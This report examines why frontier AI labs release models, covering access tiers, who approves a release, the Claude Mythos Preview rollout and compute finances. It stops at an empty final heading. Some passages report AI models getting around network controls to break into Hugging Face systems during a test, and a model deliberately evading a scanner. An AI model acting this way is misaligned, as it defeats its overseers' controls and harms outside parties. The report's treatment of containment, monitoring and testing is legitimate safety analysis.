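# Why frontier AI labs release models: the pressures from spending, investors, customers, staff, rivals, governments and public opinion

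## What counts as releasing a model, and who decides?

A frontier lab is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are independent companies with little business besides AI. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, is a unit of Google, and Meta's AI group is part of the company that owns Facebook and Instagram. An independent lab has to cover its costs from sales and money it raises, whereas Google and Meta can also use advertising profits. The field includes many companies besides these four. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve companies with published policies on severe AI risks, including Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

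Once a lab has trained a new model, it must decide whether to let outsiders use it. Many parties have a stake in that decision, including investors, business customers, staff, rivals and governments. Releasing a model means giving people outside the lab access to it, whether they are a few partners, paying developers or the public. Internal use means that only the lab's own staff and systems use the model, often for further AI research. In their own documents, labs usually use the word "deployment", which also covers internal use.

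An unreleased model can still affect outsiders. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's safety procedures.

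### From training to release

Training starts from a very large body of text, code and images. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of this material, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, after each round. These are the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. At this point the model can continue almost any text but follows instructions poorly, so staff train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever scored well. Models now practise with real tools during this stage, which makes the stage itself risky. OpenAI's post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that a lab should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of this kind.

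Pre-release testing overlaps with refinement. Staff and outside specialists test the model for dangerous abilities and behaviour, for instance by trying to provoke harmful answers (red-teaming) or measuring how much it would help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic names the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR among the outside bodies that have tested its models. The lab publishes the main results in a system card, a report that accompanies the model and covers its capabilities, known limitations, training and safety tests.

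How a test result affects release depends on the lab's safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Most frameworks set thresholds for these capabilities. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with a "High" dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the next level, "Critical", needs safeguards during development, even if the company never intends to release it.

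Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgement. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, describes the standard tests as proxies. A low score can help rule a capability out, but a high score does not prove that the model has it, so staff also weigh expert red-teaming and outside evaluations. OpenAI treats any measured ability as a minimum, because better tools or prompting may later improve the same model's performance. It has also classed models as over a threshold because it could not rule the capability out. This discretion lets a lab act on suspicion, but it also lets people who are eager for a launch, or nervous about one, argue over whether the model has crossed the threshold.

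### Who gets access, and what the lab can take back

In a limited release, a lab gives selected outsiders access to a model under conditions, either before general availability or instead of it. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview under the name Project Glasswing. Launch partners used the model for defensive security work, and the company then extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. OpenAI runs similar programmes for vetted users, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences.

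A paid developer interface, or API, reaches far more people. Other companies send requests to the model from their own software and pay by use. A consumer app such as ChatGPT makes the model available to the general public. In both cases, the parameters stay on computers that the lab or its cloud partner runs, and inference, the work of running the trained model to answer requests, happens there too. The lab can therefore cut off access to the model. It loses that ability when it publishes open weights, since anyone can then download the parameters and run the model on their own machines.

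| Form of access | Who can use the model | What the lab can reverse | What it cannot reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff and the lab's own systems | All access, at short notice | Code the model has written and actions it has taken |
| Limited release | Selected outsiders, on conditions | Each partner's access | What the partners have learned or built with it |
| Paid developer interface | Paying developers and, through them, their customers | Access, safeguards, price, the version on offer | Answers already delivered, and rival models trained on them |
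| Consumer app | The public | The same, and the lab can swap the model behind the app | Answers already given, and public knowledge of what the model can do |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Only its own hosting, support and future versions | The release itself |

Internal use is the simplest to reverse. OpenAI found that a model built to work for long periods had deliberately got around a scanner, and it paused staff use of the model after such incidents. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reported that monitored internal use had exposed behaviour that earlier tests had missed. Staff use is therefore a further round of testing, one that exposes the lab's own systems to any failures.

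Once outsiders have access, the lab can cut off an account or retire a model, but it cannot take back the outputs. A competitor may have used them to train its own model, which is called distillation. OpenAI looks for customers who do this or who seek help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it can compare evidence across accounts because the traffic passes through its systems. With open weights, that evidence does not exist. The download also leaves out the filters that the lab runs around the model, and a skilled user can retrain the model until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Open weights are less common among the most capable models. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) describes most open models as competing on cost, control and speed of response instead of at the frontier. Lehane is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and OpenAI sells access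 to closed models.

### Several decisions in one

Releasing a model involves several decisions. The lab chooses when to release it, who can use it, how strict the safeguards should be and what to charge. It also chooses which version to offer, since it can sell a smaller or more restricted one and keep the strongest for itself.

OpenAI's recent models show that safeguards, access and price are separate choices in a release. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by requiring stronger safeguards and continuing towards a release. For Rosalind, its life-sciences model, OpenAI limited access to vetted users and set the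 price at three times that of the previous model.

A given pressure may therefore affect one of these choices but not the others. A rival's launch most directly affects the date. A shortage of chips can lead to a higher price or a cap on use without delaying the launch. An alarming result in a biology test may lead to tighter filters for the public and full access for a few laboratories. Evidence that a lab brought a launch forward by two weeks does not show that it would otherwise have kept the model back. It also does not show that the lab cut its testing, although it might have.

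### Who signs off

The labs' published procedures deal with severe harm and mostly leave price, marketing and launch dates to ordinary management, so what follows describes who can stop a release on safety grounds. METR compared twelve companies' policies and found that nine contained conditions for halting a deployment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 since 8 July, gives one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a formal part in the decision. The officer approves relevant development and deployment decisions on the basis of the company's risk assessments. The officer also reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy, monitors whether work under the policy has enough resources, receives reports of suspected breaches, and interprets the policy where judgement is needed.

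The officer shares the final say with the chief executive. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the models it has released and on some that it uses only internally. Staff specialists draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment plans. They pass their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust have to give their own approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer, but it gives staff some oversight. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and staff can report breaches anonymously.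 If a complaint concerns the officer, at least one person who receives it must be a board member.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a regular schedule rather than at each launch. It publishes a system card for a new model family, but must publish a separate risk analysis at launch only if the model is significantly more capable than every model whose main risks it has already analysed publicly. If the company determines that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating AI research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. In the next Risk Report, it looks back at how it made the decision.

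**OpenAI.** Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Unlike Anthropic's officer, the group has no power of approval. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. For models within the scope of the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI must also write down why the remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning fail. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its safety rules, though OpenAI still applied the *Preparedness Framework*'s thresholds to Astra in September.

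The procedure that OpenAI set out on 18 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, splits a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. 日本時事新聞 gives the details:

- **Research.** The model trains without an internet connection, inside several layers of isolation, and monitors watch its output. OpenAI relies on containment here because it does not think alignment, meaning training a model to act as its developers intend, can yet prevent harm alone. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.
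- **From research to staff use.** The model must first pass tests of its alignment and of how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour. Some tests look for particular failures, such as evading security restrictions. Others replay records of staff work with Codex, the company's programming assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave. OpenAI regards this step as a large change in risk, since the model can now reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Filters against help with cyberattacks and biological weapons are already in place, in the same configuration as for the public.
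- **From staff use to release.** OpenAI runs further alignment and safety tests, attacks its most advanced models with automated tools, and publishes a system card. The most capable models also go to outside testers. Staff look again at the alerts that monitoring raised during internal use, for signs that the underlying model's behaviour has changed.

The first of these reviews, a mandatory alignment test before broader internal use, is the newer idea. Lehane described it as something OpenAI had introduced for Astra. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage but is not required to examine them all. It does have the final say when staff disagree over whether to make a safety incident public.

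**Google DeepMind** bases its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.0, as compared by METR in December 2025) on "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The levels cover misuse, the automation of machine-learning research, and misalignment, where a model works against its developers' intentions. When a model comes close to one of these levels, Google DeepMind draws up a response plan, and corporate governance bodies within Google, such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, are responsible for approval. The framework names no single officer with a role like the one at Anthropic, so it is harder for an outsider to tell who at Google could refuse a launch.

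## How can one model be a research result, a product, a platform and a strategic asset?

The people with a stake in a release often disagree about what kind of thing the lab is releasing. A scientist sees a new model as evidence of what a training method can do, while the sales team sees a new product to sell. A software company that has built on the previous model mostly wants to know whether its code will still run, and a defence official wants to know who else will get access. Each might choose a different launch date and list of users.

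### The four roles

One model can be a research result, a product, a platform and a strategic asset at the same time. It is a research result when the lab offers it, or its output, as evidence that other researchers can check. It is a product when customers pay to use it. It becomes a platform when other people build software or work routines that depend on it staying available and behaving as before. It is a strategic asset when it gives a company or a state an advantage over rivals or attackers that lack it.

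| Role | Who judges the model | What counts as success | What sets the timetable | What release means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research result | Other researchers | Findings that survive checking | How long the checking takes | Publishing enough for others to test the claims |
| Product | Paying customers | Sales that exceed the cost of serving them | Rivals' launches and customers' buying decisions | Putting the model on sale |
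| Platform | Developers who build on it | Applications that keep working | Support periods and notice of changes | Committing to keep a version available |
| Strategic asset | The lab's leaders and governments | A lead over rivals or attackers | How long the lead is likely to last | Admitting selected users on enforceable terms |

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), which introduced the term "foundation model", treats building a model and deploying it as separate decisions, since a lab may build one purely for research and not release it. The report also describes a foundation model as incomplete in itself, a common basis that others adapt to many tasks. This helps explain how models become platforms.

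*Foundation models are platform models* (2024) traces models' role as platforms to prompting, or instructing a model in ordinary language. A prompt changes what the model does without changing its parameters, so thousands of companies can program the same model for different purposes at once. The paper argues that this concentrates power in a few large technology companies and locks their customers in. Van der Vlist, Helmond and colleagues attribute the industry's acquisitions and partnerships to AI's evolution into a platform.

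*Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989), a study in the sociology of science, examines how the same objects served several groups at a zoology museum in Berkeley in the early twentieth century. Amateur collectors, professional biologists, a wealthy patron and university administrators were interested in the same Californian animals for different reasons, and they worked together without agreeing on those reasons. Star and Griesemer use the term "boundary objects" for things that are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way, yet stable enough for all the groups to recognise as the same thing. The museum also relied on strict collecting rules, which its director, Joseph Grinnell, wrote so that scientists could use amateurs' specimens.

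A frontier model fits this description fairly well, with the system card and the developer interface taking the place of Grinnell's rules. The comparison is weaker on conflict between groups. A biologist could study a specimen without stopping the patron from admiring it, but a lab has to decide who gets a model and when, and a decision that suits one group can shut out another.

### Where the roles conflict

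Researchers would learn most from a model with open weights, because they could inspect it, alter it and repeat experiments whenever they liked. But releasing the weights would also expose a strategic asset, since rivals and attackers could download the same files.

The conflict between science and sales is milder, because a published finding also advertises the model. Labs therefore publish a good deal but leave out what a competitor could copy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has more than 200 pages, mostly about tests. It describes the training data only in general terms, as a proprietary mix of public web information, public and private datasets, and material generated by other models. Outside scientists can learn how the model scored but have little information to explain why.

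A platform gives researchers access to models that they could not afford to train, but the lab can withdraw that access. *Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science* (2025) warns scholars about depending on companies' interfaces and about concentrated control over research infrastructure. On its page *Model deprecations*, Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, researchers lose access for ongoing and comparative studies. Developers can usually move to the successor, but a researcher who wants to repeat a study of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic retired in June 2026, cannot use Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic has committed to preserving the parameters and hopes to make old models available again at some point.

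Frequent upgrades help sell a model as a product, but they break what customers have built on it as a platform. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 at the end of August and Fable 5.2 in November. It gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to a retired model fail. *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* passed one such notice on to customers of Make, whose software links other programs into automated workflows, and warned that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would stop working. Changes to the interface can also break customers' software. In October Anthropic removed three settings from the newest version of its developer interface, including "temperature", which controls how random the answers are, and a request that still contains one of them returns an error.

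A lab can reduce this conflict by running old and new models side by side. Anthropic does this, and does not plan to retire Fable 5 before June 2027. But old models use computing capacity, and the company says it retires them to make room for new ones.

Protecting a strategic asset can reduce sales. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests and pass them to the older, weaker Opus 4.8. They redirected requests in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, so most customers lost little. But most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8, so biologists missed much of what was new in Fable 5.

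Such controls also make a platform less dependable. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Some business customers previously had arrangements for the company to store nothing. Anthropic's *Covered Models* page describes a temporary exemption for eligible customers while the company introduces a system that lets them hold the monitoring data themselves. Governments can also interrupt a platform. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) recounts how, three days after Fable 5's launch, a US export-control order led the company to switch the model off for every customer.

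### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The company had first spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment to check that it would not damage internal systems. This was the first time the company had held such a review before wide internal use of a model.

In further testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human direction. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) cites Anthropic's technical report on how often its models turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, did so only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

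On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and said it would not make it generally available. It gave access to the participants in Project Glasswing, whose launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The terms limited use to cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists the price as $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments that models process and generate). Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so partners could do much of their work without paying.

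Anthropic imposed the restriction because the same skill helps defenders and attackers, and it wanted defenders to have a head start. Anthropic stated in a footnote to the system card that its safety framework did not require the restriction. The company did not yet have safeguards it trusted to block dangerous uses by the general public.

Governments soon took an interest in who had access. A source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the US National Security Agency was one of the organisations with access that Anthropic had not named, and the agency's British counterparts said they had access through the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic then proposed adding about 70 companies, which would have brought the total to roughly 120 organisations. The White House objected, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which cited a Bloomberg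 report.

The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) reported that officials feared Anthropic did not have enough computing power to serve the newcomers without hindering the government's own use. A spokesperson replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The Star also reported that Anthropic was investigating how a small group in a private online forum had got into the model.

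The expansion went ahead on a larger scale in June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. This followed several weeks of work with existing partners, the security industry and the US government. Each new organisation had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic chose organisations whose software would cause catastrophic damage if attackers broke into it, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. On that forecast, the restriction would be useful only for a limited time, because defenders would have to fix their software before attackers could get an equivalent model elsewhere.

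One week later, Anthropic launched the successor in two forms. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted, went to the Glasswing partners. On the same day, the company marked Mythos Preview as deprecated, meaning it still worked but customers should move to a newer model.

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026), published later, on 28 July, reported Mythos Preview's best-known research result, an attack on a digital signature scheme called HAWK. Such schemes let a computer confirm who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, but no system in use relied on it. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Experts had reviewed the scheme for two years without finding the attack. The model, working with one Anthropic researcher, needed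 about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 of computing at the company's list prices.

Anthropic handled this discovery much as an academic group would. It told HAWK's designers in June, sent advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and then published a paper with code that demonstrates the attack. Other cryptographers could check the result without access to Mythos Preview, but they needed the model to repeat the search that found it. The company also helped academics at three universities build a public set of test problems for measuring how well other models break ciphers.

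A second finding, an improved attack on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher, shows how much research and sales timetables can differ. The model found the attack in about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month making sure it was correct. Publishing either result carried little risk because neither affected a system in use. Anthropic did not say what it would do with an attack on a system that people rely on, and called for academia, government and industry to help work that out.

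### Do the roles explain more than selling a product does?

A model's roles as platform and product overlap heavily. A single payment covers both, and makers of business software have long had to support old versions. The roles differ when a lab wants to change or withdraw a model, so the platform role explains notice periods and retirement dates better than it explains launches. The roles of strategic asset and product overlap too when the lab is protecting the model from a commercial rival. Fable 5's classifiers also look for attempts at distillation, and blocking these protects both the company's sales and its technical lead.

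Whether the four roles belong to one model depends on how "model" is defined. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) sorts existing definitions into groups, one of which identifies the model with what training produces, chiefly its parameters. By that definition, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model inside two systems with different filters. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes the same arrangement for the later Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, with the Mythos version open only to vetted organisations. A lab can therefore sell a model while guarding it, provided its filters can distinguish defenders' requests from attackers', which often look alike in cybersecurity.

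*Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) notes the complaint that "boundary object" has become a catch-all for anything open to more than one interpretation. The complaint applies here too, since a vaccine or a satellite also serves scientists, buyers and governments. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) warns of "counterfeit" boundary objects, words that groups wrongly believe they understand in the same way. Its subject is psychological vocabulary, but "release" carries a similar risk. Willison wrote that Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview, while the system card describes a decision to release it to a small number of partners. A rule that required testing before release would apply to the model only if "release" were used as it is in the system card.

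A sceptic could explain most of the Mythos Preview case as ordinary business. A company may hold back a dangerous product for fear of what customers will do with it, or ration one it doesn't have enough chips to serve. Free credits are like free samples, and the launch partners included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud services sell Claude. Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, though he thought the caution was justified in this case. Capacity may have mattered more than the spokesperson's reply in the spring suggests. When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic planned to include it in subscriptions for only two weeks, with any extension depending on capacity.

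Commercial motives explain the prices and the choice of users less well. Anthropic charged the same for Mythos 5 as for Fable 5, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A company interested only in revenue would probably have charged more for the less restricted version, which few customers could get. Anthropic also chose partners by how much harm an attack on them could do, and a government tried to limit their number. The model's role as a strategic asset explains these facts more easily. Commercial motives better explain OpenAI's Rosalind, which was both restricted and more expensive.

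## Why does spending on computing push a lab to release?

Computing is usually a frontier lab's largest cost. The lab commits to most of this spending a year or more ahead, before it knows how good its next model will be, and it can sell that model only after releasing it. If the launch slips, the lab must still pay its bills on schedule, while its income from the model is delayed. How strongly this pushes a lab to release depends on which costs a delay can still change and on how long the new model would have stayed ahead of its rivals.

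### What a delay can still change

Companies other than the labs do most of the capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By 30 June it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, as Global Data Center Hub (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. Cloud companies, property developers and companies that lease out chips pay for the buildings and hardware, and a developer can borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay rent. The timing of a model's release does not change what a finished data centre cost to build.

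Anthropic takes on compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for computing capacity over future years. Some are take-or-pay, so the lab pays even for capacity it doesn't use. Sean (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion on such terms, though it pays only as they deliver the capacity.

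A few computing contracts can be ended early. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The companies later signed a second contract, and the two together will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. But *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that neither side can give notice before January 2027 on the first contract or March on the second, so Anthropic would save nothing on either contract by postponing a launch from December to February.

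The third cost is the training run. Once the run has finished, this is a sunk cost, because the money is spent whether the lab releases the model or delays it. Managers may feel that they must have something to show for a billion-dollar run, but only future sales, not the amount already spent, can justify releasing the model this month instead of next.

Inference is the only large cost that depends on the launch, since an unreleased model needs no chips to serve customers. Holding the model back saves money only if the lab has not already committed to pay for those chips, or if it has another use for them.

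### Anthropic's results and its bills

Anthropic published its accounts in a prospectus, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares. It filed the first version on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results on 2 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the revenue and operating results for the second and third quarters. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures. The growth rates come from CNBC, as quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026).

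| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the quarter before | Operating result | Computing cost | Computing cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.73 billion | 132% | Loss of about $1.67 billion | About $3.3 billion | About 70 cents |
| Second | $11.56 billion | 144% | Profit of $974 million | $5.6 billion | 48 cents |
| Third | $16.96 billion | 47% | Loss of $567 million | $9.86 billion | 58 cents |

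Anthropic's computing spending per dollar of revenue, shown in the last column, had been falling fast from $2.51 in the first quarter of 2025, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. It rose again in the third quarter of 2026 because Anthropic had to buy $5.0 billion of capacity on short-term contracts, at a much higher price than it pays under its multi-year deals. The operating loss also includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges and stock-based pay, Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion. Its margin on that basis fell from 19% to 15%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

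Anthropic has committed to spend far more on computing than its customers have committed to spend with Anthropic. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) describes this mismatch as the main financial danger. About 80% of the company's revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay according to use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. As of June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future business. Anthropic has been offering discounts to those who sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend. It wrote in its prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

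Some of Anthropic's power and data-centre contracts last 20 years, while its chip leases from Broadcom last five. The company orders computing capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, so it has to order capacity for early 2028 around now, for models it has not yet trained and customers who may have gone elsewhere by then.

### Why the total rose from $800 billion to $895 billion

The October prospectus left the total of Anthropic's commitments blank, so reporters and analysts added up the parts. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) put the total at $542 billion to $567 billion, including an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of Google-designed chips for 2028 to 2031 that Anthropic had left out of its table of commitments. Kahn's total was as high as $750 billion. Parekh added up the commitments partner by partner and got about $800 billion, as did *Anthropic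 Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

In the November amendment, Anthropic filled in the blank with $895.4 billion. This total covers purchase contracts and leases, including leases that have not begun and agreements signed after 30 September. Much of the apparent $95 billion increase in a week comes from replacing outsiders' totals with the company's own, though some of it was new, as the commitment to Google's cloud grew from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the two filings. A further amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

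The total is a poor guide to the pressure on any one launch. About half of it falls after 2030, and roughly $213.8 billion is in arrangements that Anthropic or a supplier can still end, or that depend on conditions such as the supplier raising finance. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) also lists $150 billion to $175 billion of likely payments that the total leaves out because those contracts don't set a dollar amount.

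The payments due in the next year matter more. Anthropic has to pay its suppliers $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026. Four quarters of revenue at the third quarter's level would total about $67.8 billion, which would not quite cover those payments, even before staff pay. The company therefore needs to grow soon. It is in no danger of running out of money this winter, though, because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and it plans to raise more by selling shares.

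### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has less financial room. It is still a private company, so its figures come from documents for investors and from people who have seen them. Third-quarter revenue reached $10 billion, up from about $6.7 billion in the second, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, but fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue. The adjusted figure excludes $2.6 billion of stock pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), so the fair comparison is with Anthropic's adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion.

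The two companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes everything that cloud partners sell on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of sales in some channels. This makes Anthropic's revenue look larger by comparison, but it should affect the operating result much less, because Anthropic deducts the partners' share as a cost.

Computing also took up a large part of OpenAI's spending in 2025. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors), OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. OpenAI has found some income that does not depend on a new model. It began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reported that by August they were on course to bring in $1 billion a year. A year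 of that income would cover about eight days of OpenAI's losses at the third quarter's rate.

Google is harder to compare because its parent company, Alphabet, does not report Gemini's revenue and costs separately. The clearest figure is the $121.3 billion that Anthropic, a rival, has promised to Google's cloud business. Google owns data centres and also rents them out, so if a Gemini launch slips, it can sell the spare capacity to someone else, perhaps Anthropic. An independent lab with take-or-pay contracts cannot resell its spare capacity so easily.

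### Why a model earns for only a short time

A lab has reason to release a finished model soon, because the model loses value quickly as cheaper models match it. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $100 today would cost about $65 in two months and $28 in six. The cost of some abilities has fallen even faster. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

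Epoch AI's figure is for the lowest price on the market for a fixed level of performance, and one lab's prices can fall much more slowly. Contract discounts and price cuts on new model versions took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. If all its prices had fallen at Epoch AI's rate, they would have almost halved in those three months, and the same usage would have brought in over $5 billion less. Anthropic probably avoided this because many customers want the best model available and move to each new one as it appears. It can keep its prices up this way only while it has something better to sell, and it has replaced its best Fable model twice since June.

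Recent results fit this account. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter growth to new models and products that widened use. OpenAI's growth recovered as demand picked up for its more recent models, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's slower growth partly on models that customers liked less, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them.

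This evidence does not isolate the effect of a launch. OpenAI also cut prices aggressively, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and Mowshowitz mentions claims that summer is a slow season. Anthropic's rules on storing customers' data may also have put some buyers off Fable. The quarterly figures support the view that income follows the quality of a lab's models, but they don't show how much launching a model a month earlier is worth.

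### What a two-month delay costs

Suppose a new model would add $500 million a month in gross profit (revenue minus the cost of serving customers) to what the lab's older models earn. The extra profit would last only until a rival launched an equally good model.

| Illustrative case | Months in the lead | Extra gross profit | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now, with a rival due in six months | 6 | $3 billion | None |
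| Launch two months late, with the rival's date unchanged | 4 | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Launch two months late, with no rival setting the end date | 6 | $3 billion, two months later | About $50 million, at 10% interest a year |

In the middle case, the lab loses a third of what the model would have earned over its lifetime. In the last case, it earns the same money later and loses roughly the interest. This twentyfold difference comes entirely from an assumption about the rival. Real cases probably fall somewhere between the two. A competitor that is already training its next model will finish at the same time regardless of when the lab launches, but one that copies the released model's features or trains on its answers cannot start until the launch.

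The example assumes that the lab avoids the cost of serving customers while it waits, but the lab may have already committed to pay for the chips. Suppose the $500 million is $800 million in monthly revenue minus $300 million for computing. If the chips sit idle, each month of delay costs the lab $800 million, because it loses the revenue and still pays for the chips. If researchers use the chips for work worth $300 million a month, the cost of delay falls to $500 million a month.

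This calculation leaves out Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments because the company owes the same amount on either date. The commitments do affect how easily a lab can bear the loss from a delay. Losing $1 billion would give a company with Anthropic's reserves a bad quarter. OpenAI is losing more than ten times that amount every three months and is raising money from investors, so it might find the same delay harder to explain.

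On these figures, one more week of safety testing costs about $115 million if a rival's release date is fixed and about $6 million if it is open. A two-month delay pays for itself if it saves the lab at least $1 billion in expected losses, for instance by cutting the chance of a $10 billion disaster by ten percentage points. This calculation counts harm to other people only if the lab loses money as a result, perhaps through lawsuits or departing customers.

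### When computing holds a release back

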